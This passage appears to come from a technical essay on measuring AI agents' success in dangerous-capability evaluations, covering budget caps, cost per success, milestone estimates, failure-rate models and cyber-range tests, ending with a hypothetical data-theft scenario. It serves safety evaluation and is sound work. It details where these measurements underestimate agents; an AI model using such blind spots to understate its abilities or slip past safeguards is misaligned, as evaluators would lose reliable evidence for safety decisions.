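| SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified | 152 | 180 | 18.5% |
| Prometheus | SWE-bench Lite | 87 | 136 | 56.6% |
| Prometheus | SWE-bench Verified | 147 | 221 | 50.7% |

The failed runs also vary more in length, especially for OpenHands and Prometheus. OpenHands's longest successful and longest failed runs both have 295 to 297 entries on each benchmark, which suggests that a common limit stopped some of its runs. If so, its failed runs would have been even longer without the limit.

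Much of the difference may come from the tasks, because hard tasks produce both long runs and failures. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found the usual pattern of longer failed runs when it pooled all tasks for 19 coding agents. It then compared the agents' runs within each of 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, and there the successful runs were about 10% longer than the failed ones. Because this comparison is between different agents, the result may partly reflect stronger agents working for longer.

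Very short runs also tended to fail in *Fara-1.5* (2026), which trained computer-use models in three sizes, because the agent answered too soon. Success was most common in slightly longer runs and then declined steadily with length. The smaller models took more steps on average, mostly because of failed runs. On tasks that all three sizes solved, their successful runs were about equally long, so the higher averages are weak evidence that smaller models work less efficiently.

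Majgaonkar and colleagues suggest stopping long runs early to save computing costs. That makes sense for a company that wants its bugs fixed cheaply, but it is risky in a test for dangerous abilities, because an agent often solves the hardest tasks last.

### Larger budgets and late successes

AISI and Irregular tested how much better models do on cyber tasks when a tight budget cap is raised. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens and Irregular up to 1,000 turns. They found that recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget. Older models gained less from larger budgets.

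In AISI's hypothetical example, a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment. Low token caps also shorten a model's measured time horizon. AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate the true success rates precisely, and that the pattern may not hold outside cyber tasks.

McFadyen and colleagues tested this in other fields. In their main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, attempted five benchmarks, with ten runs per task. In five runs, the harness reported whether each submitted answer was correct. In the other five, it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. When a conversation grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended if three in a row were equivalent.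 The researchers also used existing data from two AISI cyber tests, which covered a partly different set of models.

The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the top of the usual range to the cap. A curve counted as still rising if its slope over the last doubling of the budget was at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain in points | Models still improving at the cap |
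|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some, partly depending on feedback |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One or two, depending on feedback |
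| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |
| Cyber challenges (71 tasks) | – | 50 million | – | All ten |
| The Last Ones (cyber range) | – | 100 million | – | Three of five |

The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading, because the cap was only 1.4 times the top of the usual range. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points, compared with about one point on SWE-Bench Pro. The gains also varied widely between models. On FrontierMath, the standard deviation was 11 points, nearly as large as the average gain.

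Whether a curve counts as still rising can depend on one or two runs. A slope of one point per tenfold increase is 0.3 points per doubling. With five runs on each of 100 tasks, that is one or two extra successes out of 500. FrontierMath had 12 tasks, so a single success in the second half of the budget put a model well above the threshold.

Flat curves can also come from the rules of the test. With feedback on SWE-Bench Pro, only 0.3% of runs ran out of tokens, compared with 13.2% on TerminalBench. Another 31.0% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and a larger token cap could not have helped them. It would be wrong to treat these runs as censored, because the harness stopped them for seeming stuck. An evaluator can count them as failures under these rules, although some might have succeeded if allowed to continue.

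Newer models did better mainly because they solved tasks that older ones couldn't and succeeded more often across repeated runs. On four of the six benchmarks McFadyen and colleagues checked, newer models also used fewer output tokens per solved task, but they showed no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. An evaluator who tracks only the length of successful runs could therefore miss most of the progress between generations.

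### Milestones reached on a cyber range

McFadyen and colleagues plot five models' progress through The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, against the tokens spent. They measure progress as the average share of the 32 milestones reached over five runs per model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, levelled off within the budget, apparently because it could get no further. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview also levelled off, close to the end of the attack. The three models released between these two were still making progress at 100 million tokens.

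A curve like this shows progress long before any run reaches the goal, but an average can hide large differences between runs. In AISI's first test of Mythos Preview, the average was 22 steps, but three of the ten attempts were complete, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. It's possible that few or none of the runs stopped near 22. Only the individual curves can show whether the incomplete runs were slowly approaching the goal or stuck at the same obstacle, which matters when estimating step counts.

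### What a success costs

Irregular's measure, the cost per success, charges the failed attempts to the successful ones. In the ten-run example without the crashed run, the agent spent 240 steps on five successes and 400 on four failures, or 128 steps per success. The same figure follows from

cost per success = average successful run + (failures per success) × average failed run,

which is 48 + 0.8 × 100 = 128. (Adding the 50 steps lost in the crash would bring it to 138.)

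The same nine runs show what would have happened with a lower cap, assuming the agent would have behaved in the same way:

| Cap | Successes | Steps used | Steps per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 180 | 180 |
| 35 | 3 | 300 | 100 |
| 60 | 4 | 450 | 113 |
| 90 | 5 | 600 | 120 |
| 100 | 5 | 640 | 128 |

As on the difficult cyber tasks, the cost falls at first and then rises, and AISI recommends looking for the low point to avoid overspending. In the example, the low point is at 35 steps, where the agent succeeds in only a third of its runs. The low point is a good guide to what repeated attempts would cost someone who can retry freely, but it is a poor cap for measuring what an agent can do, because an evaluator who used it here would miss two of the five successes.

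Cost per success can also distinguish agents with similar scores. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark of scientific programming, Anthropic's Fable solved 67.1% of tasks at an estimated $7.90 per task, and OpenAI's Astra solved 63.1% at $3.56. Each success therefore cost about $11.80 for Fable and $5.60 for Astra.

When retries are possible, several short runs can be as good as one long one. If the success rates in the table are accurate, two independent attempts capped at 35 steps have a 1 − (2/3)² = 56% chance of at least one success, the same as a single attempt capped at 100. The two short attempts average 67 steps in total, and the long one averages 71.

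*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) gives a general way to compare them. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the better option is the one with the higher value of

−ln(1 − p) / c.

The logarithm comes from multiplying the chances of failure across attempts. In the paper's tests, independent attempts did better than long runs for the same money, partly because rereading the conversation adds to the cost of long runs.

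Whether it helps to split a token budget across several runs depends on the task and the size of the budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that shared the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. At the largest budgets, splitting raised the score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting began to help only at 23 to 30 million tokens, because smaller budgets left each run with too few tokens. The newest models gained least from splitting.

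*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports a similar turning point. Its researchers gave four agent systems between 100,000 and 100 million tokens and rated the solutions on the Elo scale used in chess. All the systems kept improving, but each tenfold increase in tokens added less than the one before. The best of ten independent sessions beats another single session ten times out of eleven, which is equivalent to a gain of about 400 Elo points. Several systems gained more than that from a tenfold longer session when budgets were small, but all of them gained less at the largest budgets.

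### Choosing a cap and the number of runs

A long run shows what would have happened at every lower cap, but a short run reveals nothing about higher ones. An evaluator can therefore start high and work down:

1. Run a few attempts per task with the highest cap the budget allows. Record when each success occurs and why every other run ended.
2. Plot the success curve and count the successes in the second half of the budget. In the ten-run example, two of the five came after step 50, so the cap is probably too low.
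3. If the curve still rises, raise the cap, or report the result as a minimum. If no successes come late and few runs reach the cap, a lower one will do for the remaining runs.
4. Calculate the cost per success at several caps, and report the lowest along with the success rate at that cap.
5. Spend what is left on more runs or more tasks, and give a confidence interval for each result.

Step 3 can give a wrong result if the agent knows its limit. When Huang, Hua and colleagues told models to finish in one turn, the models often did, although they took several turns in uncapped runs. An evaluator who plans to tell the agent about a lower cap should rerun some tasks that way.

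With ten runs, the uncertainty is large. Greenwood's formula gives the standard error of a Kaplan-Meier estimate as

S(b) · √(sum of d / (n(n − d))).

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses it for agent runs. In the ten-run example, the standard error at step 90 is 17 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 21% to 86%. The median could be as low as 35 steps or above the cap. Halving the interval's width would take about 40 runs.

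For an average over many tasks, more runs help only up to a point. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of the average success rate over M tasks with N runs each as

(τ² + w/N) / M.

Here τ² is the variance of the true success probability between tasks, and w is the average variance of a single run. Suppose τ² = 0.09 and w = 0.16. Thirty tasks with five runs each give a standard error of 6.4 points. Increasing this to twenty runs per task, or 600 in total, lowers the error only to 5.7 points. Sixty tasks with five runs each lower it to 4.5 points with only 300 runs. This calculation applies when the tasks represent a larger set of similar ones. If the evaluator cares about one particular task, such as a specific attack, only more runs of that task will help.

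An evaluator with a long stream of tasks doesn't have to run all of them. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) presents PROBE, a method that predicts an upper bound on the steps the agent needs to succeed at each task, aiming for, say, 90% of the bounds to hold. PROBE runs a random selection of the tasks, each only up to its bound. If the agent doesn't succeed within the bound on a task that had a 25% chance of being selected, PROBE counts four misses to account for similar tasks it skipped. It uses these counts to raise or lower later bounds.

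This weighting alone produced bounds that were higher than necessary. PROBE also uses a model's guess of how likely the agent was to miss the bound, with a correction that keeps the error rate right on average even if the guesses are bad. PROBE came closer to the 90% target than weighting alone on coding, document retrieval and instruction-following tasks, and its bounds were lower on coding and retrieval.

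The guarantee applies to the average over all tasks, so the bounds could fail on most of the hard ones. If more than 10% of the tasks are impossible for the agent, no finite bounds can meet the target. In the coding experiment, Maor Lotan and colleagues used the total length of each recorded run, so those bounds predict when a run ends, not when it succeeds.

### Extrapolating from short runs

The steady gains that AISI found suggest that success at small budgets could be extrapolated to larger ones, but the estimate may be too high. In the ten-run example, success rises from 10% at step 20 to 30% at step 35, or about 25 percentage points per doubling of steps. Continuing that trend to step 100 gives 68%, while the full runs gave 53%. With so few runs, the gap could be chance, but the trend must level off eventually because success cannot exceed 100%, and short runs don't show when that will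 happen.

Agents also differ in how long they keep improving. After ten minutes in *ScienceIDE*, Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks and Fable 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra at about 31 minutes, so an evaluator who stopped at ten minutes would have ranked them in the wrong order. Between 20 minutes and an hour, Astra gained 2.0 percentage points, Fable 11.8 and Qwen3.8 Max 30.2. No single growth rate would have predicted all three gains.

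Some tasks need a minimum amount of time before success is likely. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents rewrite tasks to reach a target level of difficulty for another model. Raising the time limit from 45 to 180 minutes increased Kimi K3's score from 0.184 to 0.541. The agent can learn how hard a draft is only by running the other model on it, and 45 minutes left little time to do that and adjust the draft.

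Forecasting from a single unfinished run seems especially unreliable. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) showed forecasters the first 5% to 20% of a research agent's run and asked how its best score would change. None of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, did better than assuming no further progress. The scores rise in sudden jumps separated by long flat stretches, and the models predicted gains that didn't happen. Several runs of the same task were more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol was noticeably better at ranking tasks by their remaining room for improvement when it saw eight runs instead of two. Evaluators may therefore be able to use short runs to decide which tasks should get a larger budget, even if they can't predict the final result.

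Extrapolating to more attempts has a different weakness. Suppose an agent tries each task once and solves half of them. If every task has a 50% chance of success, a second attempt at each would raise the share solved to 75%. But if it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, the share would stay at 50%. One attempt per task can't distinguish these cases. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that the problem remains with any fixed number of attempts, although more attempts narrow the range of possible answers. It recommends publishing that range alongside any forecast.

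An evaluator can test an extrapolation method on existing runs. For example, they could take runs capped at 50 million tokens, fit the curve using only the successes in the first 10 million, and compare the prediction with what happened later. A method that works for older models may still fail for a new one that makes better use of long runs, so the evaluator still needs some full runs of the new model. The method also needs some early successes. If an agent has never succeeded, its curve is flat at zero, and the evaluator has to use milestones instead.

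## Estimating from milestones when the agent almost never finishes

An agent that succeeds in only one of a thousand runs may still complete each part of the task much more often. Suppose the task has three parts, and the agent completes each part in one of ten attempts. Its chance of completing all three in a row is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. The evaluator can measure each 10% rate with a hundred short runs.

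The multiplication assumes that every successful run passes through the same milestones in the same order, and it leaves out what happens after a failed attempt. Either problem can change the estimate by a large factor.

### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. The evaluator lists the milestones in order and prepares a starting state for each one, in which the earlier milestones are already complete. The agent then makes several attempts from each state. With k milestones, the estimated probability of success is

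P = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ,

where pᵢ is the share of attempts that complete milestone i.

Splitting the task makes the estimate much more precise. In the example, 300 full runs would have a 74% chance of producing no successes. A hundred attempts at each of the three milestones would produce about ten successes per milestone, and the standard error of the product would be about half the estimate. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) show in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that if the milestones are necessary, a hundred attempts per milestone give an estimate at least as precise as a hundred full runs. In the example, the variance is more than 30 times lower.

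Phuong and colleagues used the method to test whether models could acquire resources or set up their own infrastructure. They prepared the starting states from human-written solutions and gave the agent ten attempts at each milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports in a reanalysis that both Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra failed every unguided attempt at "Implement paper", a task with four milestones.

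Multiplying four success rates of zero would give a probability of exactly zero for the whole task, but ten failures at a milestone don't prove that success is impossible. Phuong and colleagues therefore started by treating every success rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After ten failures, the average estimate of each milestone's success rate is then 1/12. For the whole task, they reported an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700.

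### Counting how much help the agent needs

For tasks on which milestones are not enough, Phuong and colleagues proposed expert best-of-N. Whenever the agent has to act, it generates N possible replies. The evaluator sorts them from most to least probable according to the model, and a human expert picks the first one that would make progress. If the expert picks the reply in position i, the method multiplies the estimated success probability by

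1 / (i(i + 1)),

which is 1/2 for the first reply, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These weights add up to 1 over all positions, so the method treats them as the probability that the agent would have made each choice by itself. It can also express the expert's help as information, with log₂(i(i + 1)) bits for each choice.

Suppose a task takes five replies, and the expert picks positions 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2. The estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/576, or about 0.17%, and the expert has provided about 9.2 bits of help.

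The weights at least halve the estimate for each reply, even when almost any reply would do, so a task that takes twenty replies can never score above about one in a million. Højmark and colleagues give the example of adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" at the end. Each added step counts as one bit of help but hardly changes the agent's chance of success. With enough of them, the easy task gets the same score as a hard one, so no formula can convert the score into a success probability for every task.

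### Testing the estimates against full runs

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten tasks that the agents could sometimes complete, so that they could compare the estimates with success rates from full runs. The tasks had two to eight milestones and involved work such as fixing a program, calculating with a spreadsheet file or following clues through a series of folders. GPT-4o attempted six tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted the other four.

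The researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish and made 100 attempts at each milestone. For later milestones, they picked a random run that had completed the previous milestone and continued from there, rather than starting from a human-written solution. For expert best-of-N, they made three runs per task and generated 16 replies at each step.

They graded the full runs in two ways. Under strict grading, the agent had to submit the right answer at every milestone, in order. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted.

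| Task | Strict grading | Outcome grading | Milestone estimate | Its upper limit | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Marathon pace | 20% | 25% | 17.6% | 23.2% | 0.0% |
| Fibonacci square | 27% | 29% | 24.8% | 32.8% | 1.7% |
| Debugging program | 30% | 40% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 5.0% |
| Secret Santa | 38% | 48% | 31.7% | 39.8% | 1.7% |
| Collatz sequence | 72% | 76% | 66.6% | 75.3% | 13.8% |
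| Scavenger hunt | 46% | 79% | 39.2% | 47.7% | 0.4% |
| Freon volume | 58% | 91% | 55.6% | 64.9% | 0.2% |
| Food sales | 73% | 95% | 76.9% | 84.4% | 5.5% |
| Double then double | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 0.4% |

Under strict grading, the milestone method worked well. The measured success rate exceeded the upper limit only for the agent script, where the agent succeeded once in 100 runs. That one success could be luck, because an agent with a true success rate of 0.3% has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 runs.

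Under outcome grading, the milestone estimate was too low on all ten tasks, and on seven of them the measured rate was above the estimate's upper limit. The measured rate exceeded that limit by less than two percentage points on the marathon and Collatz tasks, well within the sampling error of 100 runs, but by far more on the scavenger hunt and freon tasks. On the agent-script task, the estimate was too low by a factor of 30. This is one task with three successes, but it is the only one of the ten where success was rare, which is the situation milestones are meant for.

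The estimate is too low when the agent can reach the goal in more than one way, because the product is the probability of success along only one route. In the server example, an agent could skip the milestone "configuration corrected" by giving the port on the command line. Højmark and colleagues point out that an agent can solve a crossword, or fix several bugs in a large program, in many different orders. Their ten tasks were highly sequential, which should have favoured the method, so they expect larger errors on complex tasks.

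The starting states can also distort the estimate. Only seven of the 100 attempts at the first milestone of the agent script succeeded, and the attempts at the second milestone started from those poor solutions. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%, above the measured rate under either kind of grading.

Expert best-of-N did much worse. It underestimated the outcome-graded success rate on every task, by factors of about 4 to more than 400, even though the researchers left failed runs out of the average. In "Double then double", where the agent only has to keep doubling a number, it succeeded in 96% of runs. Expert best-of-N estimated the probability at 0.4%, or about 1 in 256, which is the score the method gives for eight first choices in a row.

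In a test for dangerous abilities, underestimating the agent is more harmful than overestimating it. An evaluator can treat a milestone estimate as a rough minimum for what the agent can do, provided the starting states are realistic, but not as a maximum.

### What the agent loses when it fails

The product is the probability that the agent finishes the task in one pass without any failure. Many agents can try again after a failure, and the number of attempts they need depends on how much progress they lose each time.

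Suppose a task has four milestones, and each attempt at a milestone succeeds with probability 0.5. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs an average of two attempts per milestone, or eight in total.

Now suppose that every failure sends the agent back to the start. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate the average number of attempts by dividing them into trials. A trial begins at the first milestone and ends at the first failure or at the goal. The agent always makes the first attempt of a trial, makes the second with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/4 and the fourth with probability 1/8, so a trial has 1.875 attempts on average. Each trial succeeds with probability 1/16, so the agent needs 16 trials on average, or 16 × 1.875 = 30 attempts.

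For any success probability p, the two averages are

4/p if the agent keeps its progress, and (1 + p + p² + p³)/p⁴ if it has to start over.

Some tasks fall between these extremes because they save progress at certain points. The table includes one that saves progress once, after the second milestone.

| Success probability per milestone | Progress kept | Saved after the second milestone | Every failure restarts the task |
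|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 12 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 220 | 11,110 |

The rule hardly matters for an agent that rarely fails, but its effect becomes very large as the success rate falls. To convert attempts into steps, the evaluator also needs the average length of an attempt. If each attempt takes 20 steps, the agent in the middle row needs an average of 160 steps when it keeps its progress and 600 when it has to start over.

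The chance of finishing within a budget changes in the same way. With eight attempts, the agent in the middle row has a 64% chance of finishing if it keeps its progress and a 19% chance if it starts over. The milestone method's estimate is 1/16, or about 6%, which matches neither figure.

The evaluator has to study the target as well as the agent to choose the right rule. A stolen password usually keeps working after an intruder fails at the next stage. But if the failure triggers an alarm and a defender resets every password, the intruder has to start again.

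### What ten failures at each milestone can prove

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply these rules to records in which the agent never succeeded, which they call clean sheets. They ask how many attempts an agent could make in real use before its chance of completing the task might exceed a chosen limit. For the two Gemini models' record of ten failures at each of four milestones, they set the limit at 1% and the confidence level at 97.5%.

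If the agent had the same success probability p at every milestone, the chance of 40 failures would be (1 − p)⁴⁰. This is below 2.5% when p is above 8.8%, so 8.8% is the highest plausible value given the record. The four milestones could have different rates, but equal rates give the largest product.

If every failure restarts the task, the agent needs four successes in a row. In B attempts, there are B − 3 places where such a series could end, and each has a probability of at most 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. The chance of finishing is therefore at most

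(B − 3) · p⁴,

which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.

This formula slightly overestimates the risk, because an agent that has just failed partway through can't have started a new series during those attempts. A computer search over all compatible success rates shows that the limit holds for up to 185 attempts but not for 186.

If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes are enough, even if they aren't in a row. With p at 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in ten attempts but more than 1% in eleven. So from the same 40 test failures, we can put the chance of reaching the goal below 1% for 169 or 185 attempts if the successes must come in a row, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

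The difference grows with the budget. For a limit of 0.01% over a million attempts, the evaluator would need about 1,200 test failures if the agent always has to start over and about 16 million if it keeps its progress. The required number grows roughly with the fourth root of the budget in the first case and in proportion to the budget in the second.

All these figures assume that, in real use, the agent's chance at each milestone is never higher than its chance from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the test does not check it. It could fail, for example, if an agent that reached a milestone by itself has notes or knowledge that the prepared state lacks, or if an agent that keeps trying learns from its failures.

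Success at different milestones may also depend on the same hidden factor. Suppose one network in ten runs outdated software, and the agent can complete both milestones of an attack there but neither anywhere else. An evaluator who tests each milestone on randomly chosen networks would measure a 10% success rate for each and multiply them to get 1%, but the true probability of completing the attack is 10%.

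The assumption matters more as the number of milestones grows, because each one adds another factor to the product. With ten failures at each of eight milestones, the formula covers more than 500 million attempts if every failure restarts the task. The evaluator has run only twice as many tests as with four milestones, so nearly all of this apparent safety comes from multiplying the factors together.

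The calculation also assumes that the agent skips no milestones and takes no alternative routes. Tests by Højmark and colleagues showed that agents take alternative routes even in tasks that seem to have only one route.

### A constant chance of failure

An evaluator who has no milestone results can still make a rough prediction from the length of the task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple model in which an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing during each minute the task would take a person.

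The model follows from dividing a task into n short subtasks of equal length. If the agent succeeds at each with probability q, the outcomes are independent and a single failure ruins the task, then the agent succeeds with probability qⁿ. Doubling the length of the task squares the probability. Written in terms of human time t, this is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour has a 25% chance on a two-hour task and a 6% chance on a four-hour task.

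Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's logistic curve, although it has one adjustable parameter instead of two. It fitted some AI models better and others worse. Under this curve, an agent's 80% horizon is 32% of its 50% horizon, but in METR's measurements it is about 17% to 25%. Ord called the evidence only suggestive.

Two curves can agree on tasks where an agent often succeeds but give very different predictions for tasks where it rarely does. For o3, the half-life model predicts 3% success on tasks of about nine hours, while the logistic curve with the illustrative slope used earlier predicts 20%. On a task of 37 hours, the half-life model predicts a success rate of about one in a million, and the logistic curve predicts about 7%.

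In a 2026 analysis, Gus Hamilton fitted curves that let the failure rate change during a task, and the best fits had a declining rate. Ord then changed his mind, accepting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the rate is probably not constant. If the rate declines, the half-life model underestimates an agent's chance of success on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and overestimates it on shorter ones.

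However, a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if the failure rate is constant within each task. Suppose an agent's half-life is four hours on the easier half of the tasks and 15 minutes on the harder half. It succeeds on 84% of the easier one-hour tasks and 6% of the harder ones, for an average of 45%. At four hours, it succeeds on 50% of the easier tasks and almost none of the harder ones, for an average of 25%. With a single constant failure rate, 45% at one hour would imply only 4% at four hours. The failure rate seems to decline with length because the successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easier group.

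Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of success against task length cannot settle the question, however good the data. Under certain assumptions, repeated runs of the same task can. If a task has a constant failure rate λ, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is

e^(−λt) · e^(−λt) = e^(−2λt),

which is the chance of one success on a task twice as long. This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, so it also holds for their average if the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. If the failure rate declines during a task, the matching task is more than twice as long. If the rate rises, it is less than twice as long.

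Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs. In the older of two releases, the matching task was less than twice as long for all five frontier models, which is evidence against a constant or declining failure rate. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. There was no clear evidence of a declining rate for any model.

The test assumes that a long task is like a short one that goes on for longer, which METR's data cannot confirm. The apparent rise could also mean that human time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an agent. If so, an agent would solve some four-hour tasks nearly every time and others almost never. The evaluator could then learn little about one particular attack from an average success rate for four-hour tasks, whichever of these curves it came from.

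### Mistakes over many turns

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the assumption of a constant failure rate more directly, by watching models repeat one simple operation. They start from the same formula as the half-life model, but with steps instead of minutes. If a model carries out each step correctly with probability p and a single mistake ruins the task, it reaches a success rate of s on tasks of length

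H = ln s / ln p.

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% increases that to 693 steps, so a small improvement in accuracy can make a model capable of much longer tasks.

In their experiment, the model receives a list of words, each with a number. On every turn, the researchers name a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. The model doesn't have to plan or know anything beyond the list. Nearly all of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant per-turn accuracy would have to be about 95.5% or lower to explain this, far below what the model achieved at the start.

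Accuracy fell as the conversation grew longer. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones and measured accuracy on turn 100. When the history contained only correct answers, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, which suggests length itself causes mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. But wrong answers in the history made all of these models less accurate, including the largest. A model that has made one mistake is therefore more likely to make another, which contradicts the assumption that failures are independent.

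This effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do many more additions in a single turn. No tested model could do more than six at 80% accuracy without reasoning, but Claude 4 Sonnet did 432 with it and GPT-5 did 2,176. GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per addition.

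These models date from 2025. Today's agents usually reason before they act, so a constant failure rate may describe them better than it described the models that answered directly. But Sinha and colleagues also found that agents' earlier errors led to further errors in more realistic environments, including ALFWorld and WebShop.

Their measure of success also leaves out recovery, since a run counts as failed from its first mistake. In many real tasks, an agent can notice and undo a mistake. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake on 5% of its steps. If it never recovers, it has an 8% chance of completing 50 steps. If it repairs four out of five mistakes, only 1% of its steps lead to failure, and the chance rises to 61%.

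### Restarting an agent from its own intermediate states

An evaluator can observe how an agent's prospects change during a run by stopping the run at different points and continuing it many times from each. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this with a coding agent. For each point in a failed run, they estimated

V(t) = the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from step t with the steps it has left.

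If every step were equally likely to ruin the run and the agent never recovered, failures would happen at random steps, and each would cut V to zero in a single step.

The agent used the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B and had a budget of 100 steps. It attempted 150 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified eight times each. The researchers took failed runs from tasks on which the agent had succeeded in two to six of its eight attempts. They rebuilt the states of each run in a fresh container by repeating the recorded commands and comparing the results with the recording. From each saved state, the agent received its earlier messages and continued as if the run had not been interrupted.

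They saved states five or ten steps apart, ran eight continuations from each, and then added more where V seemed to drop. The 47 failed runs required 15,576 continuations, or about 331 per run. At AISI's average of $10 per full run, the same analysis of one cyber run could cost up to $3,300.

In 30 of the 47 failed runs, the chance of success fell over several steps. In the other 17, a single drop accounted for at least half of the loss. The largest drop typically came early, about 28% of the way through the run. In 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit, often when the agent adopted a wrong explanation of the bug. Success had typically become very unlikely six steps after the largest drop. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, showed a similar pattern in 60 failed runs.

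V clearly rose again in only two of the 47 runs, so the agents seldom recovered in these runs once they had gone wrong. But all 47 runs ended in failure, and recoveries should be most common in successful runs. The researchers didn't continue any successful runs from intermediate states.

Starting over can work better than continuing. The researchers chose 30 of the failed runs in which V had fallen well below the estimated success rate of a fresh start with the remaining budget, and made eight fresh starts for each. These succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. An agent that can recognize a bad position may therefore do better by giving up its progress, and a milestone estimate that assumes it always continues would be too low.

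The researchers could rebuild only 74% of the runs they tried to, because some commands gave different results the second time. The method also needs tasks with an intermediate success rate, and only 21 of the 150 tasks qualified. Of the 150, the agent solved 77 every time and never solved 28. If the agent never succeeds, V is close to zero at every step, so continuing the run doesn't show where it went wrong.

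Even when an agent almost never finishes, an evaluator can check a milestone estimate using states the agent reached itself. If the agent has reached the second milestone a few times, the evaluator can save those states, continue from each of them, and compare the success rate with the rate from the prepared state. A clearly higher rate from the agent's own states would show that the transport assumption is false for that milestone. For milestones the agent has never reached, the evaluator has only the prepared state.

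## Choosing an estimate for a safety decision

The harm from an error in any of these estimates depends on the error's direction and the decision the estimate is used for. For example, a milestone estimate that is too low can do a lot of harm if an evaluator uses it to declare a model safe, but it does little if the evaluator uses it only to decide which attack to test next.

| Decision | Dangerous error | Estimates that tend to err this way | Better choice |
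|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a cap on a run | Too few steps: the cap turns successes into failures | Lower bounds, averages over successful runs, agents' own forecasts | The success curve from runs with a high cap |
| Ranking tasks for full runs | Wrong order: a dangerous task never gets a run | Plan lengths compared across different kinds of task | An estimate that tracks T within one kind of task, plus some tasks picked at random |
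| Claiming that harm needs at least N steps | Too many steps: a shorter route gets past the safeguard | h-add, h-FF, known plans, medians, most forecasts | A lower bound from a complete list of actions |
| Claiming that a model cannot do a task | Too little ability | Milestone products, low caps, poorly prompted runs | Many full runs with the best prompts and tools available |

### One task and four decisions

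Suppose an agent is logged in to a workstation in a company network, and an evaluator wants to know whether it could steal two confidential lists, one of customers and one of staff. Both lists are on a database server, and the password for that server is on a file server. The agent can be logged in to only one machine at a time, and only the workstation can send files out of the network. Copied lists go into a folder that the agent can reach from every machine. The harness accepts a fixed set of commands, and each command is one action.

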